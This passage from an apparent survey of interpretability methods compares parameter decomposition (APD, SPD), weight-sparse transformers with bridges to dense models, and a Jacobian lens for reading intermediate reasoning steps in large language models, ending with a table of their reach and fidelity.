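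Because a component has an entry for every weight in the network, it can include weights from several layers. In the earlier example of cross-layer superposition, a neuron in layer 10 responds to the legal "party" and to "flour", and one in layer 11 responds to the legal "party" and to "goal". Suppose each neuron has a weight of 1 on each of its two inputs. The table lists the weights for the legal "party", "flour" and "goal", in that order, and omits the neurons' output weights.

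| Component | Layer 10 neuron reads | Layer 11 neuron reads |
|---|---|---|
| Legal "party" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| "Flour" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| "Goal" | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Sum, equal to the model's weights | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

When the input is a contract, only the legal component matters, and setting the other two to zero changes nothing. Splitting the legal component by layer would mean every contract needs two components instead of one, so the objective favours a single component for a feature that two layers compute together.

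The same preference could merge two steps of a multi-step circuit if they always occur together. But the merged component would keep each step's weights in their original layers, so running it would still carry out the steps in order. In the XOR network, the CLT collapsed the computation and left no second-layer features. Merging components would not do this, because they have to add up to the real weights, including those of the second-layer neuron.

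Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered some that spanned more than one layer. APD is hard to scale up. Storing 10,000 full components for the 1.2-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 1B would take 12 trillion numbers. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced later in 2025, takes less memory because it splits each weight matrix into much simpler pieces. But each piece belongs to a single layer, so researchers have to group pieces afterwards to find mechanisms that span layers.

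### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new transformers on Python code that are easier to interpret. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many of them. Most of the models have eight layers.

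To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, with everything outside it held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely reduced performance, so the models had no adequate backup routes for these tasks.

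The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In layer 0, one MLP neuron detects an opening quote of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type. The circuit uses no components from the layers in between, so there is no amplification chain to trace. The circuit also explains why the head attends to the quote, which attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns would leave out.

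Another circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. A layer 4 head copies the variable's name to the position where the code assigns the value. Later, where the type matters, a layer 6 head attends to a position marked with that name and copies the type from it. The two heads compose through keys, as in an induction circuit, and both steps are visible in the weights.

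Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of the bracket-counting circuit on new inputs. The circuit's first head computes nesting depth by averaging a bracket detector's output over the preceding text. Since this average shrinks as the text gets longer, the model should start to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a good score on the task used to find the circuit. However, the published explanation leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. These have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the six channels it covers.

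*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights. It tests the coding model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense Pythia-70M. In the sparse models but not the dense ones, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to reach frontier capabilities. In their scaling experiments, they widened the models but kept the number of layers fixed, so it is unclear whether circuits would stay small in a much deeper model.

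### Bridges to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond through "bridges", which translate between the dense and sparse models' states before every attention block and every MLP. The training loss penalises inaccurate translation. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other at a single point, and trained them to match the dense model's predictions. A hybrid that switches to the sparse model early runs through many sparse layers, so this training also penalises errors that grow from layer to layer.

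The bridged sparse model is a kind of replacement model, but each of its blocks writes only at its own depth. Unlike a CLT feature, a block can't supply a later layer's output in advance.

The published tests use a four-layer dense model. In the quote task, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated the change through the bridge. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change in a task about ending a line with a colon had a weaker effect. These tests show that the sparse model's channels correspond to meaningful directions in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps.

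### Reading a state by its effect on the last layer

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use a much cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words a state in the middle of a model makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they compute one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

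Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The derivative measures how a small change to $h_{\ell,t}$ alters the final residual stream at position $t$ and every later position. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

The Jacobian lens measures the total effect to first order, including the responses of all later blocks, whereas an edge in an attribution graph gives only a direct effect. The lens combines amplification, changes of direction and joint computation in later layers into one matrix and doesn't separate them.

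For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream holds the concept "spider" as (4, 0), but the unembedding reads the word "spider" along (0, 1). The logit lens gives it a score of 0. Now suppose that on half of all prompts, later layers copy the first coordinate into the second, and on the other half they don't. On average they copy half of it, so

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

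and "spider" gets a score of 2. It gets the same score on prompts where the later layers ignore the concept, because the average doesn't depend on the prompt. The lens therefore shows what a state tends to make the model say, which may differ from what the model does with it on a given prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens for all three tasks. When they swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model said the language was French and named a French author, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

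### Intermediate steps in large models

The lens often shows intermediate results that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate result 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

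The direction for "spider" might also contain a little of "8", in which case the exchange would swap the answers directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanging the intermediate concept with exchanging the answer. Exchanges of the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

They also compared lens directions with representations of the intermediate concepts that they had found without the lens. The part of these representations that a few lens directions can rebuild explains only about 10 to 15% of the variance. Yet swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the success rate for the remainder fell to 6%.

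Longer chains also appear. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. With depth on a scale from 0 to 100, the lens ranks 21 first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Separate patching experiments gave the same order. These steps come surprisingly late, given that Csordás and colleagues found layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B working mostly independently. The arithmetic example is a single prompt on a different model, but it suggests that some problems do use late layers in sequence.

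The tuned lens is less useful than the Jacobian lens for finding intermediate steps. On a prompt whose answer is the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens, which is trained to match the final output, shows "red" from layer 38 onwards.

### Which layers share a format

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens directions of different layers. For each layer, they computed the similarity between each pair of words' directions, then measured how well these patterns of similarity agree between layers. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the similarities, so two layers can agree even if each word's direction differs between them.

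The layers form three blocks: one covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle one from about layer 38 to layer 92 on the same scale, and a short final one. In the middle block, the readouts contain abstract concepts that persist from token to token. In the final block, they mostly show the next token. The boundaries are more gradual in some models. Individual directions also keep changing within the middle block. Between layers 38 and 58, the average cosine similarity between a word's lens direction and its unembedding direction rises from near 0 to about 0.7.

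The early readouts are mostly noise, which could mean either that early layers hold nothing of this kind or that the lens can't read it. An experiment without the lens also suggests a change near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state varied smoothly with the mixture's proportions. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other.

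The lens also has just one direction per vocabulary token, so "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". It lists concepts without showing how they relate. Its sparse readouts never explain more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. Some routine computations, such as deciding where to break a line, don't depend on the directions it finds.

### Compared with replacement models

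| Method | Models reached | Evidence of fidelity | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT graphs | 36 layers with public dictionaries; Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same top prediction on 50% of harder tokens in the 18-layer model, without error terms | Steps between features on one prompt, possibly with some missing |
| APD | Toy networks | Components add up to the original weights | Components that can span layers and keep each step in its own layer |
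| Weight-sparse training | Mostly 8 layers | The circuit consists of the model's own weights | Complete circuits for a few simple tasks |
| Bridges | 4 layers | Steering carries over to the dense model, unevenly | Circuits in a sparse stand-in |
| Jacobian lens | Claude 4.5 models, depth unpublished | Exchanges give the expected answer on 54 to 70% of two-hop prompts | Words linked to each layer's state |

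The fidelity figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The methods that give the most complete step-by-step accounts have been applied only to small models. Weight-sparse circuits, for example, show every connection and why attention heads attend where they do, but only in models that are impractical to deploy.

The Jacobian lens can be used on large models because it has few parameters. For the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, it would need 16 matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, about 67 million in total, compared with about 20 billion parameters for the CLT that Draye and colleagues trained. Its size grows only in proportion to depth. But it links each state to the end of the model, not to the next step. On the arithmetic prompt, it shows that 42 appears after 21 but not which heads or MLPs did the doubling. Showing that the order was causal required patching.

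The lens doesn't depend on a dictionary, so it could help to check a CLT. If a CLT graph for the arithmetic prompt went straight from the digits to 49, with no features for 21 or 42, the CLT would probably have skipped steps that the model takes. Before drawing that conclusion, one would need to check the graph's error nodes, because the dictionary might merely lack those features.
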